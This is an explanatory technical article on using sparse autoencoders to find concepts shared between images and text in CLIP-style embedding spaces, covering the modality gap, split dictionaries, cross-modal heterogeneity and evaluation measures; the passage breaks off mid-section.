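# Using image–text co-occurrence to recover shared concepts with sparse autoencoders

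## What does it mean for a sparse autoencoder to find a concept shared by images and text?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an internal vector of a larger model as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one concept a person can name, such as a colour, an object or a style of writing. SAEs became popular on language models, but some models place images and text in one vector space, where a concept like *red* can appear in a photograph or a sentence. An SAE for such a space could use one direction for both, or separate directions for photographs of red things and sentences about them. Ordinary SAEs mostly learn separate directions. Image–caption pairs can help counter this, because the image and caption describe the same scene.

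### Two encoders, one space

Most of these models are dual encoders, which have separate networks for images and text, with no shared weights. CLIP is the standard example. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it from scratch on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. A linear map takes each encoder's output into a joint embedding space, where it is normalised to length 1, so the dot product of an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $y$ is their cosine similarity.

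Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs, computes all $N \times N$ similarities, and adjusts both encoders so that the $N$ true pairs score high and the $N^2 - N$ false ones score low. The image-to-text half of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}.$$

The other half of the loss swaps the roles of image and text, and the total is the average of the two. The temperature $\tau$ is a learned number that ends up at 0.01 in CLIP. At that value, a caption whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than another's is about 150 times as probable. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduces SigLIP, which replaces this comparison among captions with a separate yes-or-no classification for every image–text combination in the batch. SigLIP uses less memory and works better with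 small batches, but it produces the same kind of joint space.

The CLIP loss depends only on how image–text similarities compare with one another. Suppose every image embedding had the same extra component, at right angles to everything else, and every caption embedding had the opposite component. All image–text similarities would fall by the same amount, and the fraction in the formula would not change. So a caption only has to be closer to its image than the other captions are, even if it is still far away.

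Trained models keep image and text embeddings apart, a separation called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured it in CLIP on 5,000 pairs from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. The average image embedding was 0.82 away from the average text embedding, with all embeddings on a sphere of radius 1. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) made the same measurement on six CLIP and SigLIP models and found distances from 0.72 to 1.05. Those six models picked the right partner from a batch of 256 COCO pairs between 71 and 81 per cent of the time, so a model can match images and text well despite a wide gap.

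Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues found that the outputs of a randomly initialised encoder already lie in a narrow cone, which differs between initialisations, and argued that contrastive training then preserves the separation. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed this initial separation by giving two encoders identical starting weights, then trained them on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At low temperature the two sets of embeddings separated almost as soon as training began, which suggests that the loss can create a gap as well as preserve one. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews other possible causes, including mismatched pairs, insufficient training and an imbalance of information between images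 and captions. Whatever the cause, an SAE has to reconstruct vectors from both sides of the gap.

### Embeddings as sums of directions

SAEs rest on an assumption about how embeddings carry meaning, the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that matters here, an embedding is approximately a sum of concept directions, with only a few concepts present at once:

$$x \approx \sum_{k \in S} c_k d_k, \qquad c_k \ge 0.$$

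Here $d_k$ is the direction for concept $k$, $c_k$ is the strength of that concept in the input, and $S$ is the small set of concepts present. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives the hypothesis in essentially this form. The embedding of a photograph of a red car would be some amount of *red*, some of *car* and a few other concepts. There can be many more concepts than dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere very little when only a few are active together.

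This claim is easily confused with weaker ones that have similar names. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the term's current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues, that networks represent input features as directions in activation space, and notes that "feature" is itself hard to define. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates three properties: (1) a linear classifier can distinguish a concept's values, (2) changing the value moves the embedding in a consistent direction, and (3) the whole embedding is a sum of parts. An SAE needs the third property, but a classifier that detects red from CLIP embeddings is evidence for little more than the first.

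*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that each coherent concept has a *unique* direction. This further assumption of uniqueness does little harm with one encoder but may do a lot with two. Encoders that share no weights could plausibly represent *red* with somewhat different directions, and then there would be no single direction to find.

### The autoencoder, and two ways to make it sparse

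If the hypothesis holds, extracting concepts means solving an inverse problem: given only the embeddings, work out the directions and the amounts. An SAE does this with two linear maps and a step that sets most numbers to zero. In the notation of Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*,

$$z = \Pi\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_0) + b\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_0.$$

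The vector $z$ is the code, and each of its coordinates is a latent. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary, with one direction per latent, $b_0$ and $b$ are learned offsets, and $\Pi$ is the sparsifying step. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over a large set of embeddings. The code is much longer than the embedding, but most of its coordinates are zero. Dhimoïla and colleagues use eight times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions and aim for 20 active latents per input. The loss has no term for concepts or modalities, so if latents match concepts, that is a by-product of reconstructing many embeddings from a few directions each.

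TopK is the simplest choice of $\Pi$. It keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, needs no separate encoder matrix. It starts with a residual $r$ equal to the input. At each of a fixed number of steps, it finds the dictionary direction $d_i$ with the largest absolute dot product with $r$, records $z_i = d_i \cdot r$, and subtracts $z_i d_i$ from $r$. If the directions have length 1, each step lowers the squared error by $z_i^2$.

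A made-up example in three dimensions shows how the two can differ. The dictionary contains *red* $= (1, 0, 0)$, *orange* $= (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and *car* $= (0, 0, 1)$. The embedding of a red car is $0.8$ of *red* plus $0.6$ of *car*, or $x = (0.8, 0, 0.6)$. The TopK encoder allows two active latents, has no offsets, and scores the input with the dictionary directions themselves.

- TopK computes the scores 0.8 for *red*, 0.64 for *orange* and 0.6 for *car*. It keeps *red* and *orange*. The reconstruction is about $(1.31, 0.38, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.77 on a vector of squared length 1, and the car has vanished.
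- Matching pursuit also takes *red* first, at 0.8. The residual is now $(0, 0, 0.6)$, on which *orange* scores 0 because *red* has already accounted for the overlap. *Car* scores 0.6, the next step subtracts it, and the error is 0.

This example slightly understates what TopK can do, because a trained encoder has its own weights. With encoder rows of $(1, -1.33, 0)$ for *red* and $(0, 1.67, 0)$ for *orange*, TopK would also return the right code. But when there are more directions than dimensions, no linear encoder can cancel the overlaps for every direction at once, so one-pass encoding may return a suboptimal code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) discusses this problem as the "amortization gap".

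Matching pursuit also has problems. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which turned the algorithm into an SAE, acknowledges that it is greedy. It never revises a choice, so the resulting code may not be the best overall. Dhimoïla and colleagues add that it may learn near-duplicate directions, especially for the strongest features. Because it selects by absolute value, it can also return negative amounts of a concept, which the hypothesis as written above does not allow.

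Now add a fourth direction to the example, *red car* $= (0.8, 0, 0.6)$. Matching pursuit selects it in one step, at strength 1, again with zero error. This code rebuilds the input as exactly as the earlier code, which combined *red* and *car*, and it is sparser because it uses one direction instead of two. So a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has found the parts from which the model builds its embeddings.

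### When a latent is active, and what it carries

To say whether a latent belongs to images, to text or to both, one needs a measure of how much each modality uses it. Dhimoïla and colleagues use energy, the average squared activation. For latent $k$ over a set of images,

$$E_k^{\text{img}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{images}}\big[z_k(x)^2\big],$$

and likewise for text. The image share, $E_k^{\text{img}} / (E_k^{\text{img}} + E_k^{\text{txt}})$, then runs from 0 for a latent that only text activates to 1 for one that only images activate. They count a latent as bimodal if its share lies between 0.05 and 0.95 and as unimodal otherwise, a generous band, though they report that most latents sit close to 0, 0.5 or 1, so the exact cut-off matters little. Their method for finding shared concepts builds on the assumption that such a concept has equal energy in the two modalities.

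*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses "energy" differently, to mean the average activation without the square. Suppose a latent is active on 4 per cent of images at strength 0.5 and on 1 per cent of captions at strength 1. Its squared energy is 0.01 in both modalities, so the image share is 0.5. Without the square, the averages are 0.02 for images and 0.01 for captions, and the image share is 0.67. A latent can therefore have equal squared energy in both modalities even if it activates more often in one and more strongly in the other.

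Energy describes when a latent is active but not what information it carries, and Dhimoïla and colleagues distinguish the two. Some information is specific to one modality. For example, a photograph can have cropping artefacts, which have no counterpart in a normal caption, so a latent for bad cropping should be active only on images. Other information is shared. Both a picture and a sentence can convey the colour red, so a latent for *red* should ideally be bimodal.

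A count of bimodal latents is not a count of shared concepts, because a latent can carry shared information while being active in only one modality, or be active in both without carrying any. A latent that is active on photographs of red things, and never on text, is unimodal although its information is shared. If the dictionary also has a text-only latent for *red*, the SAE has represented the concept twice without linking the two latents. A latent could also respond to bad cropping in images and to an unrelated quirk of phrasing in captions, in which case it would be classified as bimodal by its energies despite carrying nothing shared.

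### What recovery would require

Suppose the embedding space contains a concept *red*, with a direction and an amount for each input. An SAE recovers this concept if one latent's decoder column points in that direction and the latent's activation is proportional to the amount of red in each input, whether the input is an image or text. It doesn't matter whether the latent is number 12 or 88, or whether its decoder column is twice as long and all its activations half as large.

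These conditions can fail separately. A latent may have the right direction but stay inactive on half of the red inputs because a stronger neighbour displaces it, as *orange* displaced *car* above. It may be active on the right inputs but have a direction that mixes *red* with *fire engine*, so editing an embedding along that direction changes both. Or the SAE may have good directions and activations within each modality but use latent 12 for images and latent 88 for text. Kaushik and colleagues call the extreme version of this a modality-split dictionary, in which no image code shares an active latent with any text code, even that of the image's own caption. Each half of such a dictionary might look excellent on its own, but the dictionary would be useless for steering image retrieval with a concept taken from text.

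It is hard to match latent 12 to latent 88 using separate collections of images and text. Comparing how often the two are active is not enough, because many unrelated latents will have similar rates. Comparing their directions is also unreliable, because the modality gap may have separated them. Inspecting the inputs that activate each latent most works for *red* but scales badly to thousands of latents.

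Dhimoïla and colleagues describe the difficulty more generally. They model a scene as a sparse list of concepts, which one process renders as an image and another as text. The encoder and the SAE together are meant to recover the concepts by inverting this rendering. Without further constraints, infinitely many inversions fit the data. They argue that knowing which modality each item came from is not enough to identify the right one.

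Pairing records which image and caption came from the same list, information that neither collection contains on its own. Suppose latent 12 is active on 2 per cent of images and latent 88 on 2 per cent of captions. If they were independent, both would be active on about 0.04 per cent of pairs. If they both track *red*, and captions reliably mention it, the figure would be close to 2 per cent, fifty times as high. Researchers can use this co-occurrence after training, to match the separate image and caption latents that the SAE has learned for one concept, or during training, to favour dictionaries in which a single latent represents the concept in both images and captions.

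However, image–text co-occurrence is a signal about whole scenes, so individual concepts have to be inferred from it. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which weakens the co-activation of image and text latents that represent the same concept. And if every red thing in the data were a fire engine, the image latent for *red* would co-activate as strongly with the text latent for *fire engine* as with the text latent for *red*.

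## Why do ordinary sparse autoencoders learn separate image and text features?

Much of the evidence that ordinary SAEs separate images from text comes from Papadimitriou and colleagues. They trained SAEs on CLIP, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP2, and the autoregressive model AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next element of a sequence. The data were 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions. The SAEs used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the number of active latents for a whole batch, so a busy scene can use more latents than a plain one.

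### How complete the split is

Papadimitriou and colleagues computed the share of each latent's unsquared energy that came from images. In all four models, this share was most often close to 0 or 1, with a smaller group of latents around 0.5. When they weighted each latent by its energy, the middle group almost disappeared. They show this in histograms and give no exact percentage.

The split between image and text features seems to be repeatable across training runs for the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction, but it is harder to draw firm conclusions about rare concepts. Five SAEs with 4,096 latents each were trained on SigLIP2 embeddings from different random starting points. When the latents of any two runs were matched one to one to align their directions as closely as possible, their average similarity was only 0.16. But 512 of the latents carried about 99 per cent of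 the energy, and among those the similarity was 0.92. Latents for rare things, such as yaks, changed from run to run. Varying the training data from five images per caption to five captions per image changed how many latents each modality received, but the high-energy latents stayed much the same.

A dictionary fully split by modality is an idealisation. Kaushik and colleagues trained an ordinary TopK SAE with 8,192 latents on CLIP embeddings of COCO, then ran 10,000 unseen pairs through it. They found 5,364 latents active on both modalities, 2,118 on images only, 652 on text only and 58 on neither. About two thirds of the latents are bimodal by this count, but it requires only one activation in each modality. A latent that is equally strong on 900 images and one caption counts as bimodal, although its image share is 0.999. The counts are compatible with the earlier result if most latents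 belong mainly to one modality and few belong to it exclusively.

The split between image and text features also depends on the type of SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found this split in ordinary SAEs, but its matching-pursuit SAE recovered multimodal features of CLIP that SAEs with linear encoders missed.

### Unimodal latents that barely encode modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether a latent that is active only on images has a direction that means "this is an image". They projected all the embeddings onto each latent's direction and measured how accurately the result separated images from text. An accuracy of 1 means that the direction is aligned with modality, and 0.5 means that it is unrelated to modality. Many high-energy latents scored close to 1. But a substantial number of latents, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, scored close to 0.5, even though most latents in these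 dictionaries are active in only one modality.

Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the separate features to the sparsifying step, which keeps only latents that score above a cut-off. This turns a small difference in scores into an all-or-nothing difference in the codes. Suppose a latent scores about 0.30 on dog photographs and 0.26 on dog captions, and the cut-off is 0.28. The latent is active on every dog photograph and on no dog caption, so another latent has to represent dogs in captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues plot a real case in which the image and text scores overlap heavily but only captions pass the cut-off.

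To find such counterparts, they defined the Bridge Score. For latents $i$ and $j$ with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[z_i(x)\,z_j(y)\big]\;(d_i \cdot d_j),$$

where the average runs over images $x$ and their own captions $y$. The first factor is large if latent $i$ tends to be active on the image when latent $j$ is active on the caption. The second is the cosine similarity of the two directions. The links are often many-to-many: an image latent for surfboards connects to a cluster of text latents for related descriptions.

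The first factor, co-activation, is the average product of the two latents' activations, with no correction for chance. An image latent and an unrelated text latent, each active at strength 1 on half of its inputs, have a co-activation of 0.25, while two latents that track yaks perfectly, at strength 1 on one pair in a thousand, have only 0.001. A high score can therefore reflect how often the latents are active more than whether they share a meaning. The second factor rests on the assumption that a shared concept has similar directions in images and text, since two latents at right angles score zero however reliably they are active together.

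### Why a split dictionary can be cheaper

A toy case shows why an SAE might prefer two latents for one concept. Let every dog photograph be a *dog* direction plus an offset common to all images, and every dog caption be the same *dog* direction plus an offset common to all text:

$$x = d + g_{\text{img}}, \qquad y = d + g_{\text{txt}}.$$

All three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The dictionary {*dog*, *image*, *text*} reconstructs both embeddings exactly, using two active latents for each, and the *dog* latent is active on both. The dictionary {*dog + image*, *dog + text*} also reconstructs both exactly but uses only one active latent for each, and the photograph and caption have no active latent in common. An SAE with a limited number of active latents does better with the second dictionary, because the latent it frees can represent some other detail.

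The split dictionary has less of an advantage when there are more concepts. For $n$ concepts, it needs $2n$ directions, while the shared dictionary needs $n + 2$. It also can no longer reconstruct every input exactly. A photograph of a dog and a ball contains the image offset once, but adding *dog + image* to *ball + image* includes it twice. Putting half the offset in each direction corrects this, but then a photograph of a dog alone gets only half the offset. So a split dictionary uses fewer active latents but needs more directions and usually has some reconstruction error.

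The SAE's learned offset also affects whether it learns separate image and text features. If the decoder adds one offset for both modalities, it can at most remove the average of $g_{\text{img}}$ and $g_{\text{txt}}$, which leaves equal and opposite remainders on the photograph and the caption. A separate offset for each modality could remove both completely. Only $d$ would be left, and the sparsest solution would be a single *dog* latent shared by both modalities. The SAEs of Papadimitriou and colleagues, as written in their paper, have an offset in the encoder but none in the decoder, so their latents have to reconstruct the average image and the average caption. This may partly explain why so many of their high-energy latents are good modality classifiers.

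The toy case also suggests why matching pursuit finds more shared latents. Real concept directions are not exactly perpendicular to the modality offsets, so *dog* may score slightly higher on photographs than on captions, and TopK can turn that difference into separate image and text latents. If matching pursuit selects the offset first, it subtracts the offset before scoring anything else. The photograph and caption then have nearly the same residual, so *dog* scores about equally on both.

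### The case for different directions

*Same Concept, Different Directions* offers another explanation, cross-modal feature heterogeneity, which means that the same concept has one direction in image embeddings and another in text embeddings. To measure this, the paper trains one SAE on images and a separate one on text, with 8,192 latents each and 8 active per input. It then computes the correlation between every image latent and every text latent over COCO pairs. Unlike the first factor of the Bridge Score, a correlation accounts for how often each latent is active. The paper treats a high correlation as evidence that the two latents represent the same concept. It then uses the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between their decoder columns to check whether they also have the same direction.

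In CLIP, image latent 1789 and text latent 1654 both respond to baseball. They have a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42, or an angle of about 55 degrees. A matched pair of latents for policemen has a cosine distance of 0.50. Across CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, more strongly correlated pairs tend to be closer, but even pairs with correlations of at least 0.8 don't cluster near zero distance. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern.

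Some of this distance must be noise, because two SAEs trained separately would not agree perfectly even on identical data. Papadimitriou and colleagues found a similarity of 0.92 between high-energy latents from different runs, which is a distance of 0.08, so noise alone probably doesn't explain a distance of 0.42 for a well-used latent. It might explain much of the distance for rare latents. However, they used another kind of SAE. A cleaner comparison would train two image SAEs from different starting points and measure the distance between their highly correlated latents in the same way.

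The paper also gives a reason why a concept's image and text directions might differ. Contrastive training raises the similarity between an image and its caption, and each concept contributes to that similarity in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Training therefore aligns the two directions much more strongly for common concepts than for rare ones. If so, the directions for *yak* should be further apart than those for *dog*. This is harder to test because the estimated directions are least stable for rare concepts.

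If directions do differ, ordinary training has a reason to keep them apart. The paper's theory has $n$ concepts, with unit directions $\phi_i$ for images and $\psi_i$ for text, and assumes that an image and its caption have exactly the same concepts in the same amounts:

$$x = \sum_i z_i \phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i \psi_i.$$

Each concept is absent with probability $s$, independently of the others, and the results describe the limit as $s$ approaches 1. In that limit almost every input that contains any concept contains exactly one. The total reconstruction loss then comes down to how well the SAE rebuilds each direction on its own:

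$$s^{n-1}(1-s)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i\Big(\|\phi_i-\hat{\phi}_i\|^2+\|\psi_i-\hat{\psi}_i\|^2\Big) + o(1-s).$$

Here $\hat{\phi}_i$ and $\hat{\psi}_i$ are the SAE's reconstructions, $\mu_i$ is the average squared strength of concept $i$ when it is present, and $o(1-s)$ is terms that become negligible next to $1-s$. An SAE with at least $2n$ latents can give every direction its own column, which makes the sum zero. This is the paper's Corollary 1, and it means we should expect an SAE that reconstructs well to learn separate image and text features.

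The proof uses an SAE that activates only one latent per input, so every reconstruction is a multiple of a single decoder column. Two different directions therefore can't share a column without error. But this rule also excludes the solution {*dog*, *image*, *text*}, which needs two active latents. The paper's experiments allow 8 or more, so a shared direction plus a correction could work as well as separate image and text directions. Limiting each input to one concept is also what allows a modality offset to be built into every concept direction without error.

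Theorem 1 covers SAEs with fewer than $2n$ latents. Even a large dictionary can have fewer than $2n$ usable latents, because some never become active. Several directions must then share a column, and the theorem gives the optimal grouping. For two equally weighted directions with cosine similarity $\rho$, the best shared column lies halfway between them, and the loss is $1-\rho$ out of a total squared length of 2. A small dictionary therefore merges directions that are close together, even if they represent different concepts. For example, merging the image and text directions for baseball would give a loss of 0.42. If the directions for photographs of baseball and photographs of softball had a similarity of 0.7, merging them would give a loss of only 0.30. An SAE that was one column short would then combine baseball photographs with softball photographs and keep baseball photographs separate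 from baseball captions.

### The case against the training objective

Kaushik and colleagues partly attribute the separate features to training for reconstruction alone. Their main theoretical argument is that a better-aligned dictionary exists whenever a split one does. They assume $n$ image–text pairs in which each image embedding $x$ and its caption embedding $y$ have a dot product above some positive number $c$. They also assume that a fully split dictionary of $p$ directions reconstructs every embedding exactly, using at most $K$ active latents per embedding and only nonnegative activations. The proof changes the dictionary one pair at a time.

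1. Write $x$ and $y$ as sums of dictionary directions. Their dot product is then a sum over every combination of an image direction $w_i$ and a text direction $w_j$, namely $\sum_{i,j} z_{x,i}\,z_{y,j}\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$.
2. This sum exceeds $c$, so the individual terms can't all be tiny. At least one image direction and one text direction must have a dot product of at least $c / (\|z_x\|_1 \|z_y\|_1)$, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the amounts in a code. Call these directions $w_a$ and $w_b$.
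3. Split $w_b$ into a part along $w_a$ and a part at right angles to it. Add the second part to the dictionary, rescaled to length 1.
4. Rewrite the caption using $w_a$ and the new direction in place of $w_b$. The caption now needs up to $K + 1$ active latents, and it shares $w_a$ with its image, so the dot product of the two codes is positive.

Repeating this for every pair gives a dictionary of $p + n$ directions in which every image code overlaps with the code of its caption, and reconstruction is still exact.

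In the toy case, the construction aligns the codes better but doesn't recover the shared concept. If we rescale the two embeddings to length 1, the split dictionary contains $w_a = (d + g_{\text{img}})/\sqrt{2}$ and $w_b = (d + g_{\text{txt}})/\sqrt{2}$, with a dot product of 0.5. Under the construction in the proof, the caption becomes 0.5 of $w_a$ plus 0.87 of a new direction, which mixes the text offset with some *dog* and a negative amount of the image offset. The photograph and caption now share a latent, but its direction is still *dog + image*, and the dictionary has no direction for *dog* alone.

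The size of the new dictionary is another problem. In the worst case, it gains one extra direction per pair, though pairs that use the same $w_a$ and $w_b$ can share one. With millions of training pairs, the guarantee would still allow millions of extra directions, whereas the SAEs that Kaushik and colleagues train on CLIP have 8,192 latents in total. The theorem shows that a dictionary that is free to grow need not be split, but it leaves open whether an SAE of fixed size can avoid a split without doing worse on the training objective.

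Their experiments give more direct evidence. In the COCO experiment, adding a group-sparse term to the loss, which favours codes that share active latents, raised the number of latents active on both modalities from 5,364 to 6,987. The embeddings were the same, so the training method clearly has some influence on the split. But the new model, as they write it, also has a separate offset for each modality, while their standard SAE has one for both. In the toy case that change alone would remove the split, so some of the improvement may have come from the offsets.

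### Do the two explanations conflict?

They conflict less than they seem to, because the same embeddings fit both descriptions. Any two directions of length 1 can be written as

$$\phi = u + r, \qquad \psi = u - r, \qquad \text{with } u = \tfrac{1}{2}(\phi + \psi), \quad r = \tfrac{1}{2}(\phi - \psi).$$

The shared part $u$ and the remainder $r$ are always at right angles. For baseball, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, the shared part has 79 per cent of the squared length and the remainder has 21 per cent. We can describe baseball as two directions 55 degrees apart, or as one direction plus a smaller correction that depends on modality. The same algebra works for unrelated concepts, so evidence of shared meaning has to come from the image–text pairs, not from the existence of a shared part.

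The definition of heterogeneity in *Same Concept, Different Directions* doesn't separate the two descriptions either. The paper proves that if the average cosine similarity of image–caption pairs is below 1, at least one concept must have different directions in the two modalities. This follows because, under the paper's model, identical directions would make every image embedding equal to its caption embedding. By this definition, a constant offset counts as heterogeneity even if every concept is otherwise perfectly aligned.

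If the remainder is the same for every concept, an SAE can account for it with one offset per modality and use the same concept directions for images and text. If each concept has its own remainder, a shared dictionary needs a common direction for each concept plus separate corrections for images and text. For $n$ concepts with non-negative codes, the shared dictionary needs up to $3n$ directions and two active latents per concept, while a split dictionary needs $2n$ directions and one active latent. The split dictionary is then more compact, so a training objective that favours it is working as intended.

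It would therefore help to know whether the measured distances include a constant offset. Subtracting each modality's average embedding before training (centring) would have removed it, but the paper's description of the measurement doesn't include this step. Its SAEs do have bias terms, whose effect depends on where they are. A bias added in the decoder could absorb the average image or caption, leaving decoder columns much like those from centred data, whereas a bias in the encoder only changes which latents become active. If the offsets in the toy case were 0.85 times as long as *dog*, they alone would produce a distance of 0.42. The baseball result may thus reflect a real difference between concept directions, a leftover offset, or both.

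Other work on centring is mixed. *TextME* (2026), which transfers models trained on text to other modalities, treats centred embeddings as functionally equivalent. *TowerBridge* (2026) finds that centring each modality closes the gap between averages but makes retrieval worse. On COCO, centring lowered the summed recall score (maximum 600) by 20.2 points, or by 7.6 points when the embeddings were not rescaled to length 1 afterwards. If image and caption embeddings differed only by a constant offset, centring would make each pair identical and retrieval should improve. The remaining difference must therefore vary with content, but it could come from details the caption leaves out rather than from different directions for the same concept.

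The classifier test of Papadimitriou and colleagues also points to a mixture of causes. A direction like *dog + image* should separate images from text well, as many of their high-energy latents do. Latents that score near chance can't contain much of a constant offset, so their more likely causes are concept-specific differences or the sparsifying cut-off. One could test this directly by centring both modalities, retraining the two SAEs, and comparing the difference $\hat{\phi}_i - \hat{\psi}_j$ across many matched pairs of latents. If the differences shrink towards the level of training noise, most of the reported heterogeneity came from a common offset. If they stay large and point in unrelated directions, no choice of offsets will let one decoder column represent a concept exactly in both modalities.

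## How can one tell whether a shared concept has been recovered?

Researchers can directly check whether an SAE has recovered a shared concept only if they generated the embeddings themselves and so know the true directions. For CLIP and similar models, they rely on indirect signs, such as balanced energy or successful retrieval. Most of these signs can also appear in a dictionary with no shared concepts.

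### Synthetic data

In a synthetic test, researchers choose concept directions, add up a few of them to make each embedding, train an SAE on the embeddings alone, and compare the result with what they put in. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for ordinary SAEs with one kind of input. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, used about 20 per embedding, and scored each true direction $f_i$ by its most similar decoder column:

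$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j).$$

Random columns would score about 0.35 here, so a score above 0.8 is good evidence of a match. When all concepts were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the embeddings but matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a score above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. In a more realistic version, with a few common concepts and many rare ones, all four types of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all for the most common concepts.

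This score lets one column be the best match for several directions, which is a problem when there are two modalities. The image and text directions for baseball in the last section were 55 degrees apart. A column halfway between them has a similarity of 0.89 to each, so an SAE that had merged them would score as if it had recovered both.

Dhimoïla and colleagues compare the whole learned dictionary with the true one using the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one has to move the learned directions to turn them into the true ones. For two dictionaries of $K$ directions, its simplest form is

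$$\mathcal{W} = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|d_{\pi(k)} - d^*_k\|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one matchings and $d^*_k$ is a true direction. Being an average, it can hide complete failures. A distance of 0.19 could mean that every direction is off by 11 degrees, or that 13 per cent of them are at right angles to their targets and the rest are perfect.

The Wasserstein distance also doesn't measure when latents are active, so Dhimoïla and colleagues add the mean matching accuracy. They match learned latents to true concepts one to one, then average the cosine similarity between each latent's activations over the data and those of its concept. Their aligned SAE had almost the same Wasserstein distance in two experiments (0.185 and 0.184), but its matching accuracy was 0.81 in one and 0.52 in the other.

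A modality split lowers matching accuracy less than one might expect. Suppose *red* is equally strong in 100 images and 100 captions, and the SAE has an image-only latent that is active on exactly those images. The cosine similarity between the latent's activations and the concept's true activations is $100/\sqrt{100 \cdot 200}$, or 0.71, even though the latent misses every caption. If the SAE has enough latents to give every concept an image-only and a text-only copy, it can average 0.71 without any shared latents.

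*Same Concept, Different Directions* uses measures designed for concepts that have an image direction $\phi_i$ and a text direction $\psi_i$. For the feature recovery error, one feeds each true direction to the SAE as if it were an embedding and measures how well the SAE rebuilds it:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|\phi_i - \hat{\phi}_i\|^2 + \|\psi_i - \hat{\psi}_i\|^2\Big).$$

If the SAE can use only one latent, a low error means some column points in the right direction. But the paper's synthetic experiments allow 16 active latents. An SAE with columns for *red* and *car* but none for *red car* can still rebuild *red car* perfectly, so its recovery error would be zero.

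The paper measures alignment in two ways. The latent alignment error is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the code of an image and the code of its caption. The feature alignment error is the same quantity for the codes of the concept directions $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$. A latent that is active on every input can make the latent alignment error small. Suppose it always has strength 3, and the remaining latents on each side have a combined squared strength of 1 and no overlap. The cosine similarity is then $9/10$, so the error is only 0.1. The feature alignment error is harder to lower in this way, unless the constant latent is also active on isolated concept directions.

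The collapse rate is the fraction of concepts for which the same decoder column is closest to both $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$. A high rate is desirable if the two directions are identical in the data, but if they differ, it means the SAE has merged them. The rate also ignores how close the closest column is, so a useless dictionary with only one column would have a collapse rate of 100 per cent.

Even with synthetic data, it isn't always clear what the true concepts are. Dhimoïla and colleagues generate embeddings that can be described exactly either with shared directions plus modality-specific corrections or with separate image and text directions. They take the shared description as the truth when the image and text directions almost coincide (a cosine similarity of 0.999) and the separate one when they are far apart. The choice is much less clear for intermediate similarities, such as the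 0.58 measured for baseball.

### Four measures for real embeddings

Dhimoïla and colleagues have no true directions to compare against, so they first classify latents as bimodal or unimodal using the modality score, the share of a latent's energy that comes from images. A latent that is always active at the same strength scores exactly 0.5, as a perfect shared concept would. Four further measures test whether the bimodal latents behave as shared concepts should, and all four depend on this classification.

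Probing accuracy, $p_{\text{acc}}$, concerns directions. One centres the embeddings, takes their dot products with latent $k$'s direction, and uses the sign to guess whether each embedding came from the latent's own modality (or, for a bimodal latent, from an image). If $\text{acc}_k$ is the fraction of correct guesses, the latent's score is

$$s_k = \begin{cases}\text{acc}_k & \text{if } k \text{ is unimodal,}\\ 1 - 2\,|\text{acc}_k - 0.5| & \text{if } k \text{ is bimodal,}\end{cases} \qquad p_{\text{acc}} = \frac{\sum_k E_k s_k}{\sum_k E_k},$$

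where $E_k$ is the average of the latent's image and text energies. A dictionary therefore does well if its unimodal directions separate images from text and its bimodal directions don't.

The split dictionary from the last section, {*dog + image*, *dog + text*}, gets a perfect score of $p_{\text{acc}} = 1$ although nothing is shared, because both latents are unimodal and both directions separate dog photographs from dog captions without error. Weighting by energy can also hide poor concept latents. If a few strong modality latents hold 90 per cent of the energy and each scores 1, then $p_{\text{acc}}$ is at least 0.9 however badly the concept latents do.

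Functional alignment, $\rho$, is about which latents link images to their own captions. It uses the Bridge Score $B_{ij}$, the co-activation of two latents multiplied by the similarity of their directions:

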